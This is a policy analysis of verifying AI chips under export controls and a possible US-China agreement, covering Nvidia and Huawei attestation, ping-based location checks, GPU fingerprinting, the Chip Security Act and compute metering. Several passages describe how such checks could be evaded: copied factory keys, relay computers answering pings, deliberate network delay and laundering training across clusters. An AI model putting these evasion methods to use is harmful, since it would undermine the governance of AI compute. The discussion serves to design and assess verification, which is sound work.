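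A frontier training run on 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 of these racks, and a verifier would need to know which racks had worked together. Nvidia has a design that covers several machines at once, which could supply some of that evidence.

### What Huawei's chips can report

Huawei (2025) described similar features in a September 2025 security white paper. Its Ascend NPUs and the controllers that manage Ascend servers have built-in hardware roots of trust. The chips check their firmware at startup and use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group standard. With DICE, a chip derives a new secret from its built-in secret and the fingerprint of the first software it loads. If someone changes that software, the derived secret also changes, so the altered version cannot sign as the original.

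Ascend servers also work with standard TPMs, so the two companies' designs are closer in format than their separate development might suggest.

The NPU has its own TEE, which treats everything on the host as untrusted, including the operating system, drivers and AI framework, and blocks the host from reading the NPU's protected memory. The TEE produces a measurement report with the NPU's identity and security status. Huawei also describes software that keeps measuring important files, access rules and the state of the NPU while it runs, which could reveal some changes that a startup fingerprint would miss.

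The white paper is Huawei's account of its own product. Huawei reports that four pieces of boot and management software passed outside evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, but the NPU TEE is not among them. Huawei also cautions that a purchase may not include every feature in the paper, so an inspector couldn't assume that every Ascend chip in service can produce the report.

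Huawei describes a system for groups of chips, called Unisec, which admits only machines and chips that have passed measurement and encrypts the traffic between them. But Huawei lists confidential computing across whole clusters and "superpods" as future work. By the companies' own descriptions, Nvidia was ahead here by early 2026, when it announced the NVL72.

### The Ascend-CC prototype

Researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich have published a much more detailed design for confidential computing on Ascend. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) makes the NPU the only root of trust, so the host computer needs no TEE. The researchers contrast this with Nvidia's approach, which needs a TEE on the CPU.

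Dhar, Thorens and colleagues' *GUARDAIN*, a later paper on the same design, explains how it works on the Ascend 910A, which is older than the 950 line Huawei now sells. The maker programs a secret key into one-time fuses on the chip. At startup the chip measures its firmware, and it derives each session's keys from that measurement and the fused key. The owners of the AI model and of the data send both encrypted. The chip cuts off the host's access to the chip's memory before decrypting anything, and encrypts the results before restoring access.

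The chip also checks the sequence of operations used to run an AI model, such as copying data or multiplying matrices. The model's owner supplies a cryptographic code for each operation's program and another for the whole sequence. The chip recomputes these codes and stops if the host has added, removed or reordered anything. For training, the researchers joined the three stages of each step (running the model, calculating corrections and applying them) into one sequence that the chip could check.

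This goes further than ordinary attestation, which covers firmware but not what the chip then computes. An inspector could use a similar check to confirm that a chip ran only an approved program. But in the prototype the keys belong to the owners of the model and the data, so the inspector would have to join as a third party and see enough of the program to approve it, which AI companies would probably resist.

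| Test on one Ascend 910A | Added time |
|---|---|
| Running GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), 50-token input | 16.03% |
| Running GPT-Neo, 2,000-token input | 0.91% |
| Running a Llama 3 variant (8 billion parameters), 2,000-token input | 0.028% |
| Loading GPT-Neo | 50–71% |
| Training NanoGPT (162 million parameters) | 0.16% |

The large percentage slowdowns come from short jobs. Loading GPT-Neo took about 0.17 seconds longer, and on larger models the extra work was tiny compared with the ordinary calculations. Speed is therefore a weak reason to refuse attestation on a single chip.

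The links between 910A chips carry 60 gigabytes (480 gigabits) a second, but the processor cores that did the encryption managed at most 6.1 gigabytes a second, about a tenth of that. Dhar and colleagues therefore concluded that most multi-chip work would need dedicated encryption hardware. They left out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. They also assumed that the cloud company already had a system of certificates for recognizing genuine chips, which would be the hardest part to supply under a US-China agreement.

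### One verifier, two reports

Suppose a neutral inspectorate requests attestation reports from an Nvidia GPU in the United States and a Huawei NPU in China. In this example, the GPU signs with ECDSA, the NPU signs with SM2 (ECDSA's Chinese counterpart), and both reports pass every check.

| Layer | What the inspectorate needs | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Software that can read each company's report | Both reports are complete and readable |
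| Algorithm | Code for ECDSA and SM2 | A holder of each secret key signed after the nonce went out |
| Endorsement | Nvidia's and Huawei's public keys | Each company vouches for its chip's key |
| Reference values | Each company's list of good firmware | Each report names firmware that its maker approves |
| Physical security | Inspection of the chips and their design | Nothing, from the reports alone |

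The first two layers are ordinary engineering. Birkholz and colleagues expected reports to differ from maker to maker and left it to the verifier, which can translate them into verdicts with a common format. The IETF has since worked on a standard wrapper for attestation messages, which reached its 23rd draft in late 2025, according to its *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

China has similar software. Huawei's white paper describes secGear, which hides the differences between TEE hardware and gives applications one attestation procedure. This makes a mixed system easier to program, but it does not help a bank or an inspector decide whose endorsements to believe.

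Agreement gets harder with endorsements and reference values. When the IETF group wrote its 2023 document, its charter did not cover their details, though a later draft adds some. The maker also keeps changing the reference values, because each firmware update has new fingerprints. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of firmware, driver and security mode, along with the status of the manifest that holds each version's reference values. According to the matrix, systems with version 1.8.0 or later of one Hopper firmware package cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. An inspectorate that had approved only 1.7.1 would have to examine the new version quickly, or fail machines whose owners had only installed an update.

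An attestation report contains almost no information about a chip's physical security. An attacker can open the chip's package, disturb its power supply or clock so that it skips a check, or work out its signing key from its electrical behavior. An endorsement may describe the chip's defenses against such attacks, but the signature looks the same whether or not an attack has succeeded.

Attestation also cannot detect chips that send no report. If 10,000 declared NPUs all return passing reports, the inspectorate knows only that 10,000 endorsed keys responded. A government that wanted more computing power than an agreement allowed could keep another 10,000 chips in an undeclared building and never connect them to the inspectorate. Attestation can support an inventory, but the inspectorate needs another way to check that the inventory is complete.

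### When the state under inspection controls the certifier

Even for declared chips, a valid signature cannot show that the key exists only in one genuine chip. The endorser has to vouch for that, and if the endorser answers to the government under inspection, the other side is relying on that government's word.

An agreement might require every declared chip to run firmware that limits the size of training clusters. A government that wanted to run 20,000 chips without that firmware could order the chipmaker to keep a copy of each chip's key at the factory. An ordinary server could then use the copied keys to answer the inspectorate's nonces with the approved fingerprints. The inspectorate would receive valid reports for all 20,000 chips while the real chips trained a model on different firmware.

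The maker could also endorse keys that were never in any chip, publish reference values for firmware with a hidden function, or design the read-only code to report an approved fingerprint regardless of which software loads. The signatures would be valid in all three cases.

The problem applies to Nvidia and Washington as much as to Huawei and Beijing. Huawei also holds several of the roles in its own cloud. It designs the processors, runs the data centers and operates the authority that certifies its protected CPU environments. The IETF's document allows one organization to hold several roles, which is reasonable when the customer trusts that organization.

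Attestation would still help against a cheater who lacks the chipmaker's help, such as a Chinese laboratory that tried to break an agreement without Beijing's knowledge. A chipmaker that did help would have to forge attestations, which would involve engineers, copied keys and records, any of which could leak. A single proven forgery would also discredit the maker's other certificates, including those its customers rely on. That risk would probably deter Nvidia more than Huawei, because Nvidia sells worldwide while Huawei sells nearly all its AI chips in China.

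### What could make an endorsement believable

Each side's authority could countersign the other's certificates, but a second signature adds no assurance unless the second authority has checked something itself. Birkholz and colleagues describe a more useful arrangement, in which a verifier stores the keys of individual devices instead of accepting everything that a maker endorses. Inspectors could visit a data center, challenge each chip there and record the key it used to respond. They would no longer have to rely on Huawei to confirm that the chip existed, but they still couldn't tell whether Huawei had kept a copy of the key.

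**Joint key ceremonies.** A key ceremony is a witnessed procedure for creating a secret key. If a factory generates the keys on a separate machine and copies them onto the chips, anyone with access to that machine can keep copies. The risk is lower if each chip generates its own key and never releases it.

Inspectors from both countries could further reduce the risk that a maker knows a chip's key by each adding a secret random number, from which the chip would derive its final key. The chip's original secret, even if the maker had recorded it, would not be enough to reconstruct that key. The inspectors would need to enter their numbers with their own equipment, because a factory machine could record them. They could also pick some chips at random, read out their secrets, recalculate the keys and scrap those chips. This would catch a design that ignored the inspectors' numbers, but not one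 that followed the procedure and leaked its key later.

The practical obstacle is the number of chips. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 works out at more than 3,000 Huawei accelerators a day in China. To keep up with that rate, the ceremony would have to be an automated step in production, which would put foreign equipment inside factories that both governments regard as strategic.

If a maker published its firmware's source code and a way to build an identical copy of the firmware from it, inspectors could calculate the reference values themselves. They could also check the code for hidden functions. This would largely solve the problem of reference values, provided the chip measures its firmware correctly, which depends on read-only code in the silicon. Makers would object that the code contains trade secrets. Disclosure would also create a security risk, because an attacker who knows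 exactly which firmware a chip runs can look for weaknesses in that version.

**Sampling and teardown.** Inspectors could choose chips at random, strip them layer by layer under a microscope and compare the circuits with the design that the maker had declared. If a fraction *f* of the chips have altered circuits and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

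If 1% of chips are altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At about $11,000 for each Huawei 950PR, the sample would cost $3.3 million, a small fraction of the roughly $2.2 billion that 200,000 chips would cost. If only 0.1% are altered, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips to reach 95%.

The formula assumes inspectors recognize an altered circuit when they see one. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so they would have to concentrate on the root of trust and accept some risk of missing an altered circuit elsewhere. They also need to draw their sample from all the chips, including any the owner would prefer to exclude.

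Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves signs, and that nobody should expect it to be tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose nuclear inspectors aim to detect cheating. This standard is sensible when an owner tampers with an honestly made chip. It fails when the maker copies the chip's keys at the factory, because the chip is undamaged and a teardown will find nothing wrong.

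The most useful combination of measures would start at the factory, with keys that chips generate themselves and a contribution from each side's inspectors. Firmware disclosure and random teardown could then address many of the remaining problems. No government has agreed to that much access, and without it, an attestation report from the other side's chip is better treated as a declaration by that side's government than as proof.

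### If the signature algorithms have to change

Attestation assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) reports that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether ECDSA or SM2 is affected. They said that the newer US post-quantum standards are not affected and that they saw no immediate threat to the public.

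Post-quantum algorithms are replacements designed to resist quantum computers, which could eventually break both ECDSA and SM2. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum signature standards in 2024. China is running a separate programme, and its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals for new algorithms in February 2025. The two sides' next generation of chips may therefore also use different signature algorithms. Verifiers can support both, as they can with ECDSA and SM2.

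Chips already in service are harder to change, and how hard depends on which part of the chip uses the old algorithm. A signing key can sometimes be replaced. In a DICE design, or one like Ascend-CC, the chip derives its working keys from a built-in secret, so new firmware could use the same secret to derive a key for a new algorithm. The signatures would be much larger, at 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA (a NIST standard) compared with 64 bytes for a common form of ECDSA, but a data center could easily handle that.

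The new key would also need a new endorsement. While the old algorithm is still secure, a chip can prove that the new key is its own by signing it with the old one. Once someone can forge the old signatures, they could register their own key in the chip's name, so inspectors would have to enroll the chips again in person.

The code that checks firmware at startup may be impossible to fix. If the read-only memory accepts only firmware with an ECDSA signature, no update can change this. Anyone who could forge that signature could load any firmware they chose, and the rest of the measured boot would rely on it. Only replacing the chip would fully fix the problem. Huawei's white paper proposes building post-quantum algorithms directly into processors and accelerators, which would protect future chips but not existing ones.

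If one government secretly knew of a weakness that let it forge signatures the other still trusted, it could fake reports from its own chips without the maker's help, or fake a violation by the other side's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their findings before telling the public, so Chinese inspectors would have reason to doubt old-style signatures even if the weaknesses turned out to lie elsewhere.

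Replacing old chips will be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. For most of that time, inspectors would face a mix of old and new chips and would have to give less weight to reports from the old ones. Chipmakers on both sides will have to redesign their roots of trust for post-quantum algorithms anyway, so if the two governments ever want joint key ceremonies, that redesign is the easiest time to add support for them.

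## Location checks on chips from two suppliers

A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a reply signed with its attestation key. The timing relies on the speed of light, so it works the same way for an Nvidia GPU and a Huawei NPU. But identifying the chip that replied depends on who certified its key and whether anyone outside the manufacturer knows that the chip exists.

### How a timed reply limits distance

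The leading method is ping-based location verification. It uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known positions. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh, unpredictable number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
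3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The conversion is:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance to the chip, *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time. The formula halves the time because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a 10-millisecond round trip allows 5 milliseconds each way and puts the chip within 1,000 km.

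| Round trip | Maximum distance over fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light in air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Distance limits based on the speed of signals in fiber are probably good enough against a smuggler. But a government could build a chain of microwave towers, whose signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so treaty inspectors should use the larger distances that this speed allows.

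Ordinary replies take longer than the minimum because cables rarely run straight, network equipment holds data in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, and nothing can make it look closer, because no signal can travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the key is nearby, but a slow reply could come from a key that is near or far.

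So the check can prove that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside. Singapore is more than 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland. A chip just across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, could answer a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, but a chip on the mainland could not. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Johor behind a congested network.

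A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to pass messages to the real chip in Shenzhen. But Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so forwarding the server's number and getting the signature back would add at least 26 milliseconds over fiber.

Sites near a border need much closer servers. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a reply over fiber would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border. Several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

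### Smuggling and the CSET study

Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum for the amount of smuggling. Researchers at CNAS and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, have used statistical models to estimate the total.

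Any such total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that remains hidden. Feldgoise gave the examples of 50%, which would make the true total twice what investigators have found, and 90%, which would make it ten times as much.

The nonprofit C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, mapped routes that were still active in September, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

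Even so, smuggling probably explains only a minority of the Nvidia chips that IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026. The 450,000 estimate averages about 112,000 chips every six months, a sixth of IDC's 678,000. Many of the others may be weaker models. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, though that figure may include products that IDC left out.

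In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways to find diverted chips. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Category | What it involves | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in hardware for examination | No |
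| Video inspection | The owner shows the hardware on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation | Satellite signals, network connections or timed pings indicate the position | Only pings |

Every rejected method fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. GPS, for example, is more precise than a ping, but anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate its civilian signals and give a receiver a false position.

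CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The result therefore doesn't depend on one guess about the scale of smuggling, although a simulation can't account for ways of cheating that its designers left out. Pings also scale better as the number of chips grows, but inspectors would still have to visit sites to investigate leads from pings.

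*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is less than the price of 100 Huawei 950PR chips. CSET, however, called the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

CSET also warned that the shortcomings of location checks had received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. A signal takes only 0.32 milliseconds to travel 32 km through fiber and back, so even a small delay inside a building affects the distance estimate.

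A ping also can't identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU would pass every location check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify, with different methods for each.

CSET aims to make smuggling more expensive rather than stop it completely. Pings would show the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, where to look, and smugglers would have to spend money to evade the checks. CSET recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would suit US export controls, but China would have little reason to trust an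 operator certified by the US Commerce Department.

### Copied keys and hardware fingerprints

The most direct way to cheat a ping is to copy the chip's key. A smuggler with the key could leave a decoy computer in Malaysia to sign each challenge, and the replies would arrive on time while the real chip worked in China. Extracting the key would take advanced laboratory equipment, which is probably beyond most smugglers but within reach of a government. A chipmaker that kept copies of its chips' keys could cheat the same way without extracting them.

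*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences instead. The paper's program makes many parts of a GPU race to read and increase the same counter. Each part records the number it reads, and these numbers show the order in which the parts reached the counter. This order varies between GPUs, even those of the same model.

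A single fingerprint would be easy to record and replay. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which determines which parts race and how long they wait. Before a chip is sold, its fingerprints for many seeds go into a register. A server later sends the chip one of those seeds, times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the one in the register. The server should use each seed only once.

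Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the program with two seeds, ten times per seed on each GPU, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the register and the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

These are good results for a first test, but 24 chips is a very small group. Tee and Happel expect a larger group to need more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet established whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, changes temperature or moves to another data center.

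Timing looks like the hardest problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the differences that matter for location are a few milliseconds. An owner who finished the run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km over fiber. Tee and Happel recognize this danger and note that an owner could overclock the chip (run it above its normal speed). A deployable version would need a much shorter run, or one so well optimized that nobody could speed it up.

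Registering one chip would take about seven hours, assuming one seed a day for three years (about 1,100 seeds) and the experiment's eight runs per seed.

Fingerprints are attractive when there are two suppliers because they don't require a certificate from the chip's maker. American inspectors could register a Huawei Ascend chip themselves if they had access to it and knew it was genuine. But the fingerprinting program has only been tested on Nvidia GPUs, and Huawei's NPUs would need their own.

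The chip's maker would also be the most dangerous opponent, because the method fails if someone can simulate a chip quickly enough to answer a challenge without having it. Huawei's engineers know far more about an Ascend chip than foreign inspectors do. Tee and Happel suggest developing several different fingerprint programs and keeping some secret until inspectors use them, so that a cheater who had beaten every known program could still fail a new one.

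### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check on exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

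Pings are therefore only one option. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement about its chips, not a chip's signature, so its value depends on the company's honesty and the penalties for lying. CBO expects the cost to private companies to stay below the threshold that federal law sets for mandates on business.

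The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, presents this flexibility as a strength. Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning they have no internet connection, and audits would let them comply without adding one.

Audits also have weaknesses. Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, so an owner could prepare for them. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how owners can pass an audit with non-functional replica servers after sending the real chips elsewhere. A signed reply would expose a replica, so the two methods work better together than alone.

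By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was on course to become part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the defense bill's text could appear within days. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on December 4, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

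The chip industry has questioned whether the checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

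Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that Nvidia says can verify the identity and location of chips for US export compliance. The tool monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the US.

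AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also reported in 2025 that Nvidia could add pings through a firmware update, because its chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmark servers.

Nvidia can evidently report the country of many of its newer chips when their owners cooperate, but nobody has shown that the system would work against a smuggler who can extract keys. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Older Hopper chips can attest in other software, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks with H100s. Even so, millions of older chips could be outside the system at first.

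The committee's wording would require Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". If the final law keeps that phrase, Nvidia's existing tool would make it hard for the industry to argue that software checks are infeasible. Hardware fingerprints, which are still experimental, would probably have to wait for a later rule.

### When only one side's chips are on the list

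A location system needs a list of chips and where each one should be. Nvidia's sales records can provide most of that list for its exports. If a registered GPU in Malaysia stops replying, investigators know which chip is missing, who bought it and where to start looking.

A chip that stops responding to location checks gives investigators a lead but doesn't prove smuggling, because the owner may have switched it off, put it in storage or disconnected it from the internet. If 2% of a million registered chips stopped responding each month for ordinary reasons, investigators would have 20,000 innocent cases to sort through. They could look for groups of chips from one buyer that stopped responding together. The smuggler in the Malaysian case that CNAS described had ordered 2,400 chips through one reseller, and a group that large would stand out.

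If an Ascend chip fails to answer a location check, the US can't learn anything from that unless the chip is on an outside list, because otherwise nobody was expecting a reply. Huawei presumably knows which chips it has sold and to whom, but the Chip Security Act gives the US no way to obtain those records.

A treaty would also need more precise locations than export enforcement does. US officials mainly want to know whether an exported chip has reached China or another restricted country. Treaty inspectors would already know that most Ascend chips were in China, and would need to check that each one was still in the building China had declared. Pings are accurate to 20 miles at best, so they could not detect a move from a declared data center to a secret one a few miles away.

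Pings could still detect longer moves, as long as the keys had not been copied. If China declared 50,000 chips in one city and later sent them to another city 1,000 km away, the chips could no longer answer a server in the first city quickly enough. Detecting such moves would be useful for an agreement limiting how many chips each region or site could hold.

### What a mutual check would need

For a system that both governments could use, Chinese and American makers would first have to register each chip's key and declared site before the chip went into service. All 11 Chinese suppliers in IDC's count would have to take part. Pings, like attestation, would still miss any chip that its maker never registered.

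Both governments would have reason to hesitate, because a complete list would show a rival how much computing power each site has, and some of those sites may be used for military work. In the 2025 talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster nevertheless argues for international cooperation on licensing GPUs and describes "trusted sentinel modules" for checking location.

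Each side would need landmark servers near the other side's data centers. Whoever runs a server has to know that nobody has moved it or changed its clock. If the clock ran at half speed, a chip 1,000 km away would appear to be within 500 km.

An embassy could be a secure place for a server, but embassies are more useful to China than to the US. China's embassy in Washington is about 40 km from Ashburn, Virginia, the center of the largest group of data centers in the US. The US embassy in Beijing is about 300 km from Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city with many large data centers. Even with a perfect measurement, a chip 300 km from the server could be anywhere in a circle of about 280,000 square kilometers, nearly the area of Italy.

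To locate chips precisely enough to be useful, the servers would therefore have to be close to the data centers, on land that the inspected government controls. Inspectors could seal the servers in tamper-evident cases and visit them at short notice. But a government that agreed to such visits might also let inspectors into the data centers, where they could count the chips directly. Pings would then be most useful between visits, for checking that the chips had not gone far.

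The third requirement is a network path that neither side can manipulate without the other noticing. The host government controls the cables and can delay any message. It can slow every genuine reply so much that the check cannot confirm where the chip is, then blame congestion, although it cannot use delay to make a distant chip look close.

Inspectors could guard against this by placing their own sealed reference device in the data center. If replies from the device and the chips slowed down together, the network would be the likely cause. If only the chips' replies slowed down, the chips might have moved. The messages to both would have to look identical, or the host could tell them apart and delay only one set.

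The agreement would also need a rule for failed checks. Otherwise, a government could delay replies indefinitely without penalty. A sensible rule would let inspectors visit a site if its chips failed to answer in time for, say, three days in a row. This would give the host a reason to keep the network working.

A government could cheat if its chipmaker had copied the keys, even with a complete list, trustworthy servers and clean networks. One computer next to the landmark server could use the copied keys to answer for thousands of chips that were somewhere else. Only better evidence that the keys had not been copied, or a fingerprint that the maker could not simulate, would prevent this.

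### Data centers with both kinds of chip

Some third countries may end up with Nvidia and Huawei chips in the same data center. Huawei sells few AI chips abroad so far, so this will mostly matter later in the decade. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds would already put the Nvidia chips in such a data center into a tracking system, but no reporting requirement would apply to the Huawei chips.

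In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Martin reports that the rules are also meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export limits by renting chips remotely.

Location checks would help detect diversion in these countries but not remote use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases, so the authorities would need the cloud company's customer records to know which it was doing.

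A host country could require both suppliers to register their chips as a condition of import. A government that approves power and land for data centers may itself want to know what is in them. It could also run the landmark servers, which Washington and Beijing might each accept more readily than servers run by the other. Singapore, for example, is close enough to the data centers in Johor for signals to make very short round trips.

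A third country with both companies' chips would be the easiest place to try a mutual check. Neither the US nor China would have to open its own data centers, and neither would control the local network. The trial could show whether one set of servers can time replies from both companies' chips and whether the two companies will share their lists. It would show less about cheating by a government, since neither side would have its most important chips there.

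The host country would also have to resist pressure from both suppliers. Nvidia can make tracking a condition of sale because demand for its chips is strong. Huawei could compete by offering chips without tracking, unless the host applied the same rule to every supplier.

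## Metering use on chips that count differently

A chip can stay in its declared building and still take part in a training run that breaks an agreement. Usage metering is meant to catch this by counting the chip's operations. The EU's AI Act already places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (FLOP). But as Ansari notes, the EU, the US and Britain have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them. A split in hardware makes checking harder, because Nvidia and Huawei chips could do the same work and record different totals.

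### What a meter has to do

A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would overflow an ordinary 64-bit counter in about five hours, so a meter needs a larger counter or has to count in larger units.

The chip also has to keep its total through a restart. If the total went back to zero whenever the power went off, an owner could restart the chips every week and report only the last few days of work. A monotonic counter, which can only go up, would prevent this. O'Gara and colleagues list such counters among the parts that metering could use. The chip would then sign the total with its attestation key.

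In large training runs, the same computation can also be counted twice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that each chip send a signed "receipt" with every result it passes on, recording how much computation went into that result. Suppose chip A performs 100 operations and sends the result to chips B and C, which each perform 50 more. If B and C both report 150, a chip that combines their results will record 300, although the three chips performed only 200. The receipts therefore have to list each chip's contribution separately. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion paper, estimates that a log covering a million separate sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

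Receipts can also help show what the computing was for. The companion paper gives the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data center is running finished models when the whole site is training a new one. The total amount of computing would be the same in both cases, but receipts traced back from the new model, once finished, would show how much computing went into it.

The paper also warns of "laundering", in which a developer does part of the training elsewhere and brings the result into the metered cluster as ordinary data. It proposes logging the size and fingerprint of everything that enters. An inspector could then ask where a suspicious file came from, but could not tell from the fingerprint how much computing had produced it.

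Laundering is easier with two kinds of chip. A developer could start a run on Ascend chips and finish it on Nvidia ones, and each cluster's meter would count the other's work as outside data unless it accepted the other's receipts. China is already encouraging mixed systems. The industry ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for connecting the country's computing power, calls for clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators of different designs to train a single model. A meter that could read only one maker's receipts could not track the whole run.

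### Security blocks and performance counters

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits called security blocks across a chip. Each block controls a simple step that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. It works like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
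3. The authorizer signs a license for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip until a new license arrives.

The authorizer knows how much use it has licensed, which is the most the chip can have done. Actual use may be lower, because a chip that loses power loses its remaining allowance. A block that routes data would count pieces of data rather than FLOP, so someone would have to work out how much computation each piece allows.

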